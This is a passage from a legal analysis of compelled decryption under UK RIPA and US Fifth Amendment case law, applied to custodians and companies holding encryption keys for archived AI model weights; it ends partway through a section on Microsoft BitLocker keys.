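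None of the three employees has personally received a notice, so one who refused would not commit the section 53 offence, although the company could discipline her. The company could instead ask the other two people who hold shares of the key. If three of the five refused, it could no longer unlock the archive. It might then argue that it no longer possessed their shares because it had lost control of them. That argument is untested, and a court would be sceptical if the directors had encouraged the refusals.

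The police could then serve notices on the employees who refused, on the ground that a notice to the company alone had failed. Each of those employees would have to cooperate with enough others to produce the plaintext, or give up her share. An instruction from her employer to disobey the notice would not excuse her.

An employee who left the company in March and is served with a police notice in June still has a key if she kept her token. The rule about senior officers would probably not protect her, because she no longer holds the token as an employee. If she returned it, prosecutors could rely on the presumption that she still has it, but a signed receipt or an entry in the company's register should be enough to put that in question. She would still have to tell the police who received the token if they asked.

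Issuing new key shares when an employee leaves would not necessarily make her old share useless. If the company splits the same wrapping key again, her old share will not combine with the new ones, but any three old shares will still recover the key. She might therefore still possess a key within the meaning of the Act. Changing the wrapping key as well would solve this for the company's current files, but not for old copies.

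An employee who has lost her share would be much more convincing if she had promptly reported the loss and requested a replacement before the investigation than if she first explained it after receiving the notice. Her employer could still comply using three of the other four shares, so the police might have little reason to pursue her.

### The privilege against self-incrimination

*R v S and A* (2008), a Court of Appeal decision, is the leading case on whether suspects can refuse to disclose their keys. In 2007, police in Sheffield found S alone in a room with a computer. Someone appeared to have typed in part of the key to an encrypted file. The police suspected S and A of helping another man escape from the address where a counter-terrorism order required him to live. They also seized a partly encrypted disc from A's home. Both men received notices demanding their keys. When prosecutors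 charged them with refusing to comply, S and A asked the court to stop the case, arguing that the notices required them to incriminate themselves.

The Court of Appeal began with the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), which concerned answers that a company executive had to give to government inspectors. The European Court held that the right not to incriminate oneself does not normally cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents that police obtain with a warrant and samples of blood or breath. The Court of Appeal reasoned that an encryption key also has an independent existence, even if its owner keeps it only in his memory. It compared the encryption key, which reveals nothing by itself, to the key to a locked drawer that the police already had.

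The court did not accept that this fully settled the issue, because a suspect's knowledge of a key might incriminate him by showing that he knew what was on the computer. The privilege could therefore apply, but only if the data turned out to be incriminating. Even then, the court thought the interference was proportionate, because a notice served a legitimate purpose and demanded only access to data that the police lawfully held. A trial judge could also exclude evidence that the suspect had known the key. The court let the prosecutions continue.

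The ruling draws a distinction similar to the American one between papers and the act of producing them. But an American court must uphold a valid claim of privilege unless prosecutors offer immunity, whereas the Court of Appeal required the suspects to unlock the files first and left any protection to the judge at their trial. The law firm Proskauer's commentary *UK Court Parts with US Court Regarding Compelled Disclosure of Encryption Keys* (2008) noted that a federal magistrate judge in Vermont had reached the opposite result in 2007. The Court of Appeal cited the Vermont ruling with apparent approval but did not discuss its outcome.

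The comparison with a locked drawer is not entirely convincing, because a memorised passphrase is more like the safe combination in the US Supreme Court's 1988 footnote than a metal key. The English court suggested that investigators might have found the key in a shop's records, or seen it on the screen if they had arrived a little later. These examples show that a key can exist outside someone's mind, but the court accepted that only the two suspects knew how to open the files. The argument for requiring their help therefore depends more on the court's view of proportionality than on the drawer comparison.

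The court relied on judicial oversight as a safeguard and described a judge's permission as essential for any notice. This is another weakness in its reasoning, because under Schedule 2 a minister or senior police officer can sometimes give permission instead. A person who received such a notice could argue that the court's reasoning did not fully apply to her. The two suspects had also accepted that the privilege was not absolute, and they did not argue that the offence was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court did not need to rule on a broader challenge.

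The High Court followed the same approach in 2011, in a case about encrypted pen drives. It held that the circumstances in which police found the drives could justify inferring that a man might know the keys. It agreed that the privilege against self-incrimination could be relevant when a judge decided whether to permit a notice, not just at a later trial. But it considered the interference with that privilege small and entirely proportionate, and overturned a decision in the man's favour.

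These rulings give custodians of archived weights little protection under the privilege. If a custodian had stolen another developer's weights, her knowledge of the key might help prove she knew what she had. She could ask the trial judge to exclude that evidence, but she would probably still have to unlock the files. Her claim would be even weaker for a written key share or hardware token than for a passphrase, because the share or token clearly exists outside her mind. Even if a company could raise the privilege itself, it would probably get little protection under the court's reasoning.

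### How often authorities use the power

Public authorities must keep central records of their applications for notices, the notices they give and whether recipients comply. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reports inspection results each year but does not review the use of Part III where a judicial authority has given permission. Since permission from a judge is the default, this may exclude many notices from review.

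Official descriptions suggest that notices usually go to individuals rather than companies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's *Annual Report 2017* gives the example of a criminal suspect who has to supply the password to a phone. The Home Office expects authorities to demand keys mainly from individuals under investigation who have encrypted possible evidence. There seems to be little public evidence about how many companies receive notices or how many refuse to comply.

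A count of notices would understate how often companies decrypt data for the police. Before giving a notice, investigators should consider whether the key holder would help voluntarily, and they should normally consult the holder if it is a company. If an AI developer agreed at that stage to unlock a retired model, the police would not need to serve a notice.

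## Passwords and encrypted devices in United States courts, 2007–2026

Most American courts have accepted that a password is part of what a person knows, so making someone state or enter it can count as testimony under the Fifth Amendment. The English Court of Appeal, by contrast, compared a memorised key to the key of a locked drawer. American courts disagree about when the foregone-conclusion doctrine from *Fisher* lets the government compel someone to state or enter a password anyway. Some ask whether the government already knows what files are on the device, while others ask only whether it knows that the person has the password. A few refuse to apply the doctrine to passwords.

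Nearly all the cases concern suspects' own phones and computers. No US court seems to have applied these rules to AI model weights, so every point here about archives is an inference.

### The first rulings on encrypted drives

In December 2006, border officers stopped Sebastien Boucher as he drove into Vermont from Canada. His laptop was running, and an agent who looked through it saw what appeared to be child abuse images on a part of the disk labelled drive Z. Officers arrested Boucher and shut the laptop down. When investigators later restarted it, they could not open drive Z because it was encrypted.

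A grand jury subpoenaed Boucher for the password to his encrypted drive. In 2007 a magistrate judge cancelled the subpoena because giving the password would reveal that Boucher knew it and had access to the files. Prosecutors had offered to let him type it in unseen, but the judge thought this would reveal the same thing. They then asked only for a readable copy of the drive, and in 2009 a district judge ordered Boucher to provide one. A government agent had already seen some of the contents, so giving access again would add little to what the government knew. Prosecutors could not use Boucher's production of the copy to prove that the files were authentic.

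In Colorado, prosecutors accused Ramona Fricosu of mortgage fraud and wanted the contents of a laptop that police had found in her bedroom. In a recorded phone call with her former husband, who was in prison, she seemed to accept that the laptop was hers and that she could open it. In January 2012 a federal judge ordered her to produce a readable copy, but again barred prosecutors from using her act of producing it against her. The prosecutors did not appear to know what was on the laptop (The Verge Today, *Colorado encrypted laptop ruling moot hard drive decrypted*), so an appeal might have clarified how much they needed to know, but the authorities decrypted the drive first.

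A month after the Colorado order, the Eleventh Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on the question. Investigators suspected a man, whom the court called John Doe, of sharing child abuse images online. They had seized laptops and external drives from his hotel room, and a grand jury demanded the drives' readable contents. A forensic examiner admitted that the encrypted areas might be empty, because unused space on these drives looked like encrypted files. Doe refused to comply, and the trial court jailed him for contempt.

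The Eleventh Circuit overturned the contempt order. According to The Verge Today's *Defendant won't be forced to decrypt hard drive*, the government had failed to show either what was on the drives or that Doe could open them. The court reasoned that decrypting them would in effect be testimony that he knew of the files, controlled them and could unlock them.

Prosecutors had promised not to tell a jury that Doe had decrypted the drives, but they still planned to use whatever they found there. The court held that this immunity was too narrow and that, to compel him, they would also have had to give up using the files against him. If prosecutors gave that much immunity to a custodian suspected of stealing a model, they probably could not use the decrypted weights at her trial. If their real target was the company, they would lose much less by immunising her.

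### The jailing of Francis Rawls

Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer, spent more than four years in jail because he did not unlock two external hard drives. Police had seized the drives in 2015, along with phones and a Mac Pro computer, while investigating child abuse images. A federal magistrate judge ordered Rawls to unlock the devices under the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. He unlocked a phone but said he had forgotten the passwords for the drives, and the ones he tried did not work. In September 2015 a judge held him in contempt and ordered him jailed until he complied.

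The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the contempt order in 2017. Because Rawls had not appealed the original order to unlock the devices, the court considered only whether the judge had made a plain mistake about the Fifth Amendment, and it found none. The government already knew a good deal about the files. Investigators had opened the computer and found records of downloads whose hash values (short codes calculated from a file's contents) matched those of known abuse images, and Rawls's sister said he had shown her such images on the drives. In a footnote, however, the court said there was a sound argument for asking only whether the government knew that Rawls had the passwords.

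Rawls's claim to have forgotten his passwords failed because his sister had seen him enter them from memory, and he offered no evidence at the contempt hearing. A custodian of archived weights could face the same difficulty if an access log showed that she had used her passphrase a few weeks before the order. She would be much easier to believe if she had last used it nine years earlier. Custodians whose archive tests their passphrases every year will forget fewer of them, but the tests will also produce regular evidence that the custodians can comply.

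In February 2020 the Third Circuit ordered Rawls's release under a federal statute that sets an 18-month limit on jailing a witness who refuses a court order to give evidence. The government argued that Rawls was a suspect resisting a search, not a witness, but the court held that the limit applied to him. A custodian who refused a similar order would probably have the same protection in the Third Circuit. Other federal courts could read the statute differently, and the limit does not prevent a separate prosecution for criminal contempt.

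### What the government must already know

State supreme courts have split over whether suspects can be compelled to unlock their phones and computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, lists Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois as siding with the police, and Pennsylvania, Indiana and Utah as siding with suspects. The courts that sided with suspects gave different reasons, and those differences would matter a good deal to a custodian of model weights.

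In Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois, the government can compel a person to decrypt a device if it already knows that the person has the password. The Massachusetts court took this view in a 2014 case against a lawyer accused of mortgage fraud. He had told police that he could decrypt his computers but would not, so he would tell them nothing new by doing so. In 2019 the same court added that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person knows the password.

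In the New Jersey case, prosecutors sought the passcodes to two phones belonging to Robert Andrews, a former sheriff's officer accused of helping a drug suspect avoid arrest. In 2020 the New Jersey Supreme Court held 4–3 that stating a passcode is testimony, but that the government already knew everything Andrews would admit by stating it: the passcodes existed, he had them, and they would prove genuine when they opened the phones. *New Jersey Supreme Court Finds Passcode Disclosure Testimonial* (2020), by the privacy group EPIC, notes that the court stressed how narrow the search was and denied licensing a "fishing expedition". The court also thought that Andrews would have lost if the test had been whether the government already knew the phones' contents.

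Illinois followed in 2023, in a case about much less serious conduct. Prosecutors charged Keiron Sneed with forgery over two false paychecks made out to him. According to Justia's summary of *People v. Sneed*, police had a warrant for his phone but could not get past the passcode. The trial judge refused to make him provide it, but the state's supreme court disagreed and applied the foregone-conclusion doctrine to the passcode itself.

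In 2020 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that Katelin Seo, whom prosecutors had accused of harassing a man with calls and messages, did not have to unlock her phone. The court thought that unlocking it would communicate that she knew the passcode, that files existed on the phone and that she possessed them. Criminal Legal News' *Indiana Supreme Court* explains that the privilege protects this communication unless the state can show that it already has the information. The police could not say which files they expected to find. The court's focus on what the government knew about the files is close to the Eleventh Circuit's approach.

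Joseph Davis told Pennsylvania police that his computer's password was 64 characters long and that he would not give it to them because it would only hurt him. This was strong evidence that he knew the password. But in 2019 the state's supreme court held, by four votes to three, that the foregone-conclusion doctrine applied only to demands for business and financial records and could not be used to compel a password, however much the police already knew.

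The Utah Supreme Court reached a similar result on a narrower ground in 2023. Police had arrested Alfonso Valdez for kidnapping and assaulting his former girlfriend, and a detective with a warrant asked him to state his phone's passcode. He refused, and at trial the prosecution invited the jury to hold the refusal against him. According to the ABA Journal, the state compared giving a passcode to handing over a physical key. The court rejected the comparison because Valdez would have had to communicate something from his mind. It also held that the foregone-conclusion doctrine did not apply. According to a passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the doctrine helps to decide whether an act implies a statement, and saying a passcode aloud is already a statement. The ruling does not decide whether police could order someone to type in a passcode without revealing it.

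These state rulings do not bind federal courts. A custodian in Philadelphia might be able to refuse a state prosecutor under the Pennsylvania decision but still have to unlock the same device for a federal grand jury. In 2018, a federal judge in northern California, where many AI developers have their offices, took a position close to that of Massachusetts. Techdirt's *Another Federal Court Says Compelled Decryption Doesn't Raise Fifth Amendment Issues* reports that prosecutors wanted the defendant, Ryan Spencer, to decrypt his devices but did not ask for his passwords. The judge upheld the order and focused on whether Spencer was able to decrypt the devices. That decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district.

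### Kerr's argument and the reply

Orin Kerr's *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (2019) is the most developed defence of the view that knowledge of the password is enough. Kerr, a law professor, considers an investigator who hands a suspect a locked device and orders her to enter the password without revealing it.

1. A person who obeys an order implies only what she must believe in order to obey it. To unlock a device, she has to know the password, so "I know the password" is the only thing she implies.
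2. She does not have to know what is on the device. Kerr knows the passcode to his sister's phone because he once borrowed it to look something up, but knowing the passcode does not tell him what she keeps there.
3. If the government can show independently that she knows the password, it gains no evidence from her implied statement. The statement is a foregone conclusion, and she must unlock the device.

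Kerr therefore thinks the Eleventh Circuit either decided Doe's case wrongly or explained it very confusingly. In his view, the court mistook unlocking a device for collecting files and handing them over. A person who enters a password selects nothing, unlike Webster Hubbell, who had to sort his papers to answer a subpoena.

Kerr also gives a reason for having the foregone-conclusion doctrine. An order to open something produces two kinds of evidence, which he calls the "door-opening evidence" and the "treasure", and the privilege covers only the first. Without the doctrine, people could protect any file by making sure the police needed their help to reach it. Encryption already makes searches harder, and he argues that where the law is unclear, courts should avoid tilting the balance further against investigators.

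The best reply accepts much of this account of the doctrine but denies that it should apply to passwords. *Fisher* concerned specific tax papers, and the Supreme Court had no need to consider a device that might hold years of someone's private life. Law Journal Newsletters (2021) objects that the password test would expose nearly everyone who owns a phone, because the government can usually show that people know their own passcodes. *Sneed v. Illinois* (2023), a brief from the digital-rights group EFF, argues that entering a passcode is not an act of production at all. On this view, the person is using her knowledge to help the government, much as she would by answering a question, and the government cannot compel an answer merely because it could prove the same fact another way.

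Critics also dispute Kerr's claim about what unlocking communicates. His example of his sister's phone is unusual. A suspect who unlocks a device that nobody else uses gives strong evidence that she controls the device and its contents, even if in theory she might not know what they are.

Kerr's account of the implied statement seems logically right. A jury infers control of the files from a defendant's knowledge of the password, and the government can be barred from asking the jury to draw that inference. Kerr supports such a bar, though he concedes that the law is unsettled. The reply to Kerr is stronger on whether the foregone conclusion doctrine should extend to passwords at all. The Supreme Court has never said that the government can force people to state facts from memory just because it already knows them, and it compared Hubbell's compelled help to revealing the combination of a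 safe.

### A custodian who has memorised a passphrase

Suppose a grand jury is investigating whether the head of security in the example archive secretly copied a retired model. Her share of the wrapping key is on a hardware token that opens only when she types a memorised passphrase. She pleads the Fifth Amendment. We leave aside for now that she holds the share for a company.

Under Kerr's test, she would probably lose. The archive's log shows that she opened the token in March, which is good evidence that she knows the passphrase. A Massachusetts court would require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but a recent log entry in her own name might meet even that standard.

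She would not necessarily do better under the contents test. Investigators can only guess at the files on a suspect's phone, but a company normally keeps an inventory of its archived models, with a hash value for each file to detect corruption. The government could subpoena that inventory from the company and describe the weights more precisely than it described anything on Rawls's drives. It might not need to, because the passphrase decrypts only a share of a key, not the weights, and a court might hold that the share is the only content that matters.

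The choice of test would matter more if police found an encrypted drive at her home. If they could show that she used the drive every week, they could make her unlock it under Kerr's test. Under the contents test, they would also need evidence that the model was on the drive, such as a record of a large transfer from the archive. Under Pennsylvania's rule, she could refuse in both situations, as long as the demand came from a state prosecutor.

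None of this helps an employee who has no reason to fear prosecution and objects only because she thinks the weights are too dangerous to release, so she would need other grounds for objecting.

### Employees' passcodes on company phones

The head of security also holds her share on behalf of an employer, so the collective-entity rule may defeat her claim of privilege. Kearney (2015), a federal trial judge's opinion in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Bonan Huang, et al*., is the closest ruling on whether that rule covers what an employee has memorized.

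Bonan and Nan Huang were former data analysts at Capital One, a credit card bank. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued them for trading retail companies' shares on confidential information, and believed that their work phones contained bank documents. The bank owned the phones and any company documents on them, but it had let the analysts choose their own passcodes and had asked them to keep no record of the codes. When the analysts left, they returned the phones to the bank, which gave them to the SEC. The SEC could not unlock the phones and formally asked the analysts for their passcodes, but they pleaded the Fifth Amendment.

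The SEC argued that the collective-entity rule barred the analysts from pleading self-incrimination because they were custodians of the bank's records, like the company president in *Braswell*. Kearney agreed that the analysts had no right to stop anyone from producing the bank's documents. But the SEC already had the phones and was demanding the passcodes, which the bank had not assigned or tracked and which only the analysts knew. He concluded that the passcodes were personal thoughts, not corporate records, so the collective-entity rule did not apply.

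He therefore did not have to decide whether former employees are still custodians. He noted the disagreement between the Second and Eleventh Circuits, and that the Third Circuit had remarked in 1997 that a former employee who produces stolen company documents is clearly outside the *Braswell* rule.

The SEC also argued that the passcodes were a foregone conclusion because it could show that each analyst had been the only user of his or her phone. Kearney followed the Eleventh Circuit and considered what the SEC knew about the phones' contents, but the SEC had no evidence that any particular document was on either phone. He contrasted this with Boucher's laptop, whose contents an agent had seen, and with an earlier case in which the government had monitored everything a man did on his computer. He denied the SEC's request.

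Under Kerr's test, the SEC's evidence would have been the right kind, since the only user of a phone must know how to open it. But Kerr's argument is about entering a password without anyone seeing it, and the SEC wanted the analysts to reveal theirs. The Utah court would presumably have protected the analysts for that reason alone.

The ruling would help an archive custodian most if, as under the bank's policy, she chose the passphrase herself, her employer told her not to write it down, and no one else knew it. An employer that follows this ordinary security practice may therefore give its staff a privilege that it does not have itself, even though it owns the weights and the token.

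Her case would be weaker if the company had generated the passphrase and issued it to her, or kept a sealed copy. The passphrase would then look like company property that she happened to remember, and investigators could subpoena any copy. A court might also distinguish a phone passcode, which an employee chooses for a device she uses every day, from a secret whose only purpose is to guard the company's archive. Someone who accepts the job of holding a key share has arguably accepted a duty to use it when the company must comply with the law. The agency reasoning in *Braswell* supports that argument, but the limit that the Supreme Court set in *Curcio* on compelled spoken testimony seems to fit a memorised passphrase better.

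An order to type in the passphrase might fare better than the SEC's request. The company could instruct its head of security to unlock the token, just as it might tell her to open a filing cabinet, and a court could treat her act as the company's. Kearney did not have to consider this because the SEC had asked former employees to disclose their codes. Companies and their staff would be unwise to rely heavily on his opinion, because it does not bind other courts and because those employees faced a real threat of prosecution, which most custodians would not face.

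Kerr's worry about manipulation has some force here. A company could deliberately make access to its weights depend on secrets that only its employees remember, then say it would comply if its staff would help. Splitting the key, as in the example archive, does reduce the effect of any one refusal.

### Fingerprints

Some hardware tokens unlock with a fingerprint instead of a passphrase. Courts have long allowed the police to take blood, fingerprints and handwriting samples from suspects, reasoning that these reveal physical characteristics and not thoughts. Two federal appeals courts have considered whether the same reasoning applies to making a suspect unlock a phone with a thumbprint.

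The earlier ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Payne* (2024). California highway officers stopped Jeremy Payne, who was on parole, over his car's tinted windows. He refused to give them his phone's passcode. On his account, which the government accepted for the appeal, an officer then took hold of his thumb and used it to unlock the phone while he sat handcuffed in a patrol car. The officers found a video of suspected fentanyl.

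The court held that using Payne's thumb to unlock the phone was not testimony. It took no mental effort from Payne, and the officer could have done it even if Payne had been unconscious. The thumbprint also did not prove that everything on the phone was his, since a phone can be set up to accept several users' prints. The court warned that its ruling did not cover every fingerprint unlock, and that the result might have been different if the officer had made Payne choose which finger to use.

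The D.C. Circuit (2025) held in January that Peter Schwartz had testified when he was compelled to unlock his phone by placing his thumb on it himself. FBI agents had arrested him over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An agent could not remember exactly what he had said to Schwartz, but the government conceded that it had compelled him to open the phone. The court reasoned that Schwartz had in effect told the agent that he knew how to open the phone, that he controlled it and that this particular finger would work. It compared his act to a response in a lie-detector test, which is physical but reveals what someone is thinking.

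As a result, prosecutors could not use the messages they had found or the evidence from a later search that relied on them. The appeals court told the trial court to decide whether any of Schwartz's convictions could stand without that evidence. A presidential pardon then ended the case, according to Lexipol's *Compelling a Thumbprint to Unlock Phone Violated Fifth Amendment* (2025).

The D.C. Circuit considered its decision consistent with Payne's case because the officer in that case had moved Payne's thumb himself. That difference can reconcile the outcomes, but the courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Ninth Circuit thought Payne had only given access to a possible source of evidence, which is close to how Kerr describes entering a password. The D.C. Circuit thought that by unlocking the phone, Schwartz had also disclosed the existence, authenticity and ownership of the documents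 on it. That supports Kerr's critics, although the court was not deciding how the foregone-conclusion doctrine applies to passwords.

A fingerprint token therefore seems to give a custodian less protection than a memorised passphrase. In California, officers who knew which finger unlocked the token could probably press that finger to the reader, if they had lawful authority to hold her and search the token. She would have a better argument for refusing if they ordered her to unlock it herself. A token that also required a passphrase would raise all the same questions as a password.

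### The Supreme Court and the cases of 2026

The Supreme Court has had several chances to settle the law on passwords. In 2021 it declined to hear Andrews's appeal from New Jersey. Sneed petitioned the Court in October 2023. In March 2024 Utah asked it to decide, in the Utah Attorney General's *UT v. Valdez Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), whether disclosing a passcode with no meaning in itself is testimony, and whether the foregone-conclusion doctrine applies. Rokita and Barta (2024), in *Brief of Indiana and 16 Other States as Amici Curiae*, urged the Court to take the case, although Indiana's supreme court had ruled for a suspect four years earlier. Neither petition seems to have led to a decision on these questions, and no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on compelled passcodes in 2026.

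Custodians may also risk prosecution if they hand over a code that erases the data, as a case before a federal trial court in 2026 shows. Border agents demanded Samuel Tunick's phone password when he returned from a holiday in January 2025. Tunick had taken part in protests against a police training centre near Atlanta. Prosecutors say that he gave the agents a duress code, which erased the phone. They charged him 11 months later under a rarely used law against destroying property to prevent its seizure. Reason's *Border Agents Can Lie to Search Your Phone* (2026) reports that at the first hearing, in July 2026, his lawyers argued that the agents had obtained the code in violation of his Fifth and Sixth Amendment rights, and asked the court to exclude everything that followed.

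Some secure storage devices have a similar feature that destroys the key when someone enters a special code or makes too many wrong attempts. An archive's owner might want one as a defence against armed thieves. A custodian who used it when officers arrived with a warrant could face the same charge as Tunick, and her right to stay silent might not include a right to erase the key. An expert quoted by Reason thought that travellers who wipe their phones before a trip could argue that they had no specific intent to defeat an imminent search, so timing may be important. By the same logic, a company that destroyed old keys on a published schedule would be safer than one that destroyed them after learning of an investigation.

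## Companies ordered to hand over keys or unlock devices, 2013–2026

Investigators can sometimes avoid a dispute over a suspect's password by going to a company that can unlock the data. Neither the company nor the suspect can then plead self-incrimination, because companies lack the privilege and the suspect is not being forced to do anything. The best-known American disputes of this kind involved Lavabit, Apple and Microsoft, none of which was a suspect. They concerned email, phones and laptops, so any conclusion about model weights is an inference.

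### Lavabit's master keys

In June 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one customer's account at Lavabit, an email provider whose owner and sole manager was Ladar Levison. Judge Agee (2014) recounted the facts in *In Re: Under Seal* after the dispute reached the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Lavabit protected traffic between its servers and its roughly 400,000 customers with only five shared key pairs, one for each email protocol. Anyone with the private keys could read customers' traffic in transit or impersonate Lavabit's server.

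On 28 June the government obtained an order under the Pen/Trap Statute, which lets investigators record who is communicating with whom, and when, but not what they write. The order also required Lavabit to give the FBI any technical help it needed to install and use its recording device. Levison told agents the same day that he would not comply, so the government obtained a second order for the data in unencrypted form. For the next eleven days he ignored the FBI's requests to discuss it.

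On 13 July, after a district judge had summoned him to explain himself, Levison offered to have Lavabit itself collect the customer's login times, network addresses and some message headers for $2,000. Lavabit would hand them over after 60 days or whenever his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and had no way to check what Lavabit gave it.

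Three days later the government obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, which governs access to data that communications providers hold. The warrant expressly demanded the encryption keys. At a hearing that day, Levison, who had no lawyer, said he objected only to handing over the keys, because that would compromise all of his network's secure traffic. He let the FBI install its device, but without the keys the device could not pick out the suspect's data.

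Lavabit, now with a lawyer, asked the judge to cancel the warrant as too broad and too burdensome. The judge refused on 1 August. He accepted that the keys would let the government read everybody's data, but thought it reasonable to expect the government to collect only what it was entitled to. Levison then delivered the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On 5 August the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until the government had the keys. Levison supplied them two days later, after the FBI had lost six weeks of data, and shut Lavabit down.

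Lavabit and Levison appealed and lost in April 2014, but the Fourth Circuit never decided whether the government could demand the keys. They mainly argued that the Pen/Trap Statute required only the help needed to attach the device, and that Congress could not have meant such general words to cover encryption keys. The ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key* likewise argued that the court had no authority to demand keys that protected every customer. But Lavabit had not made this argument to the district judge. Judge Agee treated Levison's one-sentence objection as a personal preference, not a challenge to the district judge's power, and noted that Lavabit had later conceded that the government was entitled to the information.

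The Fourth Circuit considers a new argument in a civil case only if the lower court made a fundamental error, and Lavabit did not claim that it had. The contempt finding relied on both the Pen/Trap order and the warrant. Because the order alone was enough to support the finding, the Fourth Circuit did not consider the warrant or the constitutional objections to it.

The trial judge's decision therefore does not bind other courts, but the case is a warning to small firms that store keys. Agee did not accept Levison's lack of a lawyer as an excuse, and added that a company probably had no right to appear without one. A firm in that position would need a lawyer and a full list of objections at the first hearing.

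The Pen/Trap Statute would not apply to archived weights, because they are not communications in transit, but the trial judge's answer about breadth might. If the government wanted one model from the example archive, a judge could decide that a promise to leave the other nineteen alone was enough. A custodian could make a better offer than Levison did, because archived files do not change from day to day. A short delay would not lose evidence, and investigators could check the decrypted weights against the hash values in the developer's inventory.

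### Apple and the All Writs Act

The government wanted Apple's help to get past passcodes that Apple did not have. It relied on the All Writs Act, the statute a judge had used to order Francis Rawls to unlock his drives. In the leading case on using the Act against outsiders, *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1977) upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled by a suspected gambling operation. The Court held that judges can enlist people who have done nothing wrong, but may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on them. Justice Stevens partly dissented because he found the ruling difficult to reconcile with the principle that federal courts have only limited powers.

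In October 2015, prosecutors asked James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, to order Apple to unlock an iPhone belonging to Jun Feng, whom they suspected of dealing methamphetamine. Apple could unlock the phone because it ran an old operating system. The company had unlocked phones for the government at least 70 times before and had helped draft the proposed order. But Orenstein would not sign it until he had heard from Apple, which then opposed it. Feng pleaded guilty while Orenstein was considering the request, but the government still wanted the phone unlocked, partly to look for his suppliers and customers.

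In *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist*, decided on 29 February 2016, Orenstein (2016) refused to order Apple to assist the government. The All Writs Act allows only orders that are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", and he held that a court could not use it to give the government a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. CALEA, a 1994 statute, requires telephone carriers to help with surveillance but exempts "information services", which he thought included Apple. Congress had since debated wider duties without adopting them.

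He added that he would have refused even if the Act had applied, because all three factors he drew from the 1977 case favoured Apple.

| Factor | New York Telephone, 1977 | Apple in Brooklyn, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| How close the company is to the case | The suspects were using the company's own lines | Feng owned the phone, and Apple had no part in his crimes |
| How heavy the burden is | The work was slight, the government paid, and the company used similar devices itself | The work was contrary to what Apple sold to customers, and many more requests would follow |
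| Whether the help is necessary | The FBI could find no other way to install its device unnoticed | The government had given conflicting accounts of whether it could unlock such phones itself |

The first two factors are open to argument. Apple licensed the software on Feng's phone, and the government thought this connected the company closely enough to the case. Orenstein replied that Feng had not used the licence to commit his crimes. In assessing the burden on Apple, the government counted only the cost of the work, which was small for one old phone. Orenstein also counted the harm to Apple's reputation and its objection to being made to help.

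Orenstein had asked the government whether a court could force a drug company to supply drugs for executions if it had a conscientious objection to the death penalty. The government replied only that the answer would depend on the facts, which he took as a sign that the government's theory had no clear limit. A custodian who thinks a model is too dangerous to release could use the same reasoning to argue that an order to help decrypt it would be an unreasonable burden, even if the work took five minutes. That argument would be much weaker against a subpoena for a key she already has, because a subpoena does not depend on the All Writs Act.

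The government asked a district judge to overturn the Brooklyn ruling, but dropped the case in April 2016 after someone gave investigators the passcode.

### The San Bernardino order

A magistrate judge in California had meanwhile ordered Apple to do considerably more. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one attacker, Syed Farook, had used. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, the FBI had a search warrant and the consent of the phone's owner but could not read its encrypted contents. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes.

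*Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California on 16 February 2016, required Apple to disable a phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay the software added between attempts. The FBI could then have a computer try one passcode after another. The order suggested that Apple write special software, sign it so that the phone would accept it, and code it to run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone at its premises and give the FBI remote access. Apple had five business days to object that the work was unreasonably burdensome.

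Apple objected that others could exploit such software to break into any similar phone. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone Seized* recounts that the government asked for a delay on 21 March because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later, the government told the court that it had the data and withdrew its case. The judge cancelled her order on 29 March.

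A later inquiry by the Justice Department's inspector general showed how hard it can be for a court to judge whether a company's help is necessary. Fortune (2018) reported that an FBI unit already knew of an outside vendor whose method was 90% complete. The unit then asked the vendor to prioritize the work, and the method was ready by 16 March. The inspector general found that the FBI's statements to Congress and the court had been accurate when officials made them. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018), he also found that the head of the FBI's cryptographic unit was frustrated that the case against Apple could not continue. The phone turned out to contain only information about Farook's work.

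No appeals court ruled on either Apple case, so it is still unclear whether the All Writs Act lets courts make a company write new software to defeat its own security. The law professors Chesney and Vladeck, quoted on Durusau's blog, proposed a middle position in which a court can make a company use weaknesses its software already has but not create new ones. This would probably have favoured the government in Brooklyn and Apple in California. The distinction is sensible but hard to find in the Act's text, and a company might dispute whether a given weakness already exists.

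The same question could arise for the manufacturer of a hardware security module. Investigators who have seized a module could ask its maker to write and sign software that makes it release the wrapping key. The maker would be in much the same position as Apple in California, because it would have no key to the archive but might be the only company whose software the module accepts.

### BitLocker keys for three laptops in Guam

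BitLocker is Microsoft's software for encrypting the drive of a Windows computer, and a recovery key opens the drive if the user forgets the password. Forbes' *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data, Exposing Major Privacy Flaw* (2026) reported in January that the FBI had served Microsoft with a search warrant early in 2025 for the recovery keys to three laptops. Investigators in Guam thought the laptops held evidence of a plot to steal Covid unemployment money. Microsoft handed over the keys.

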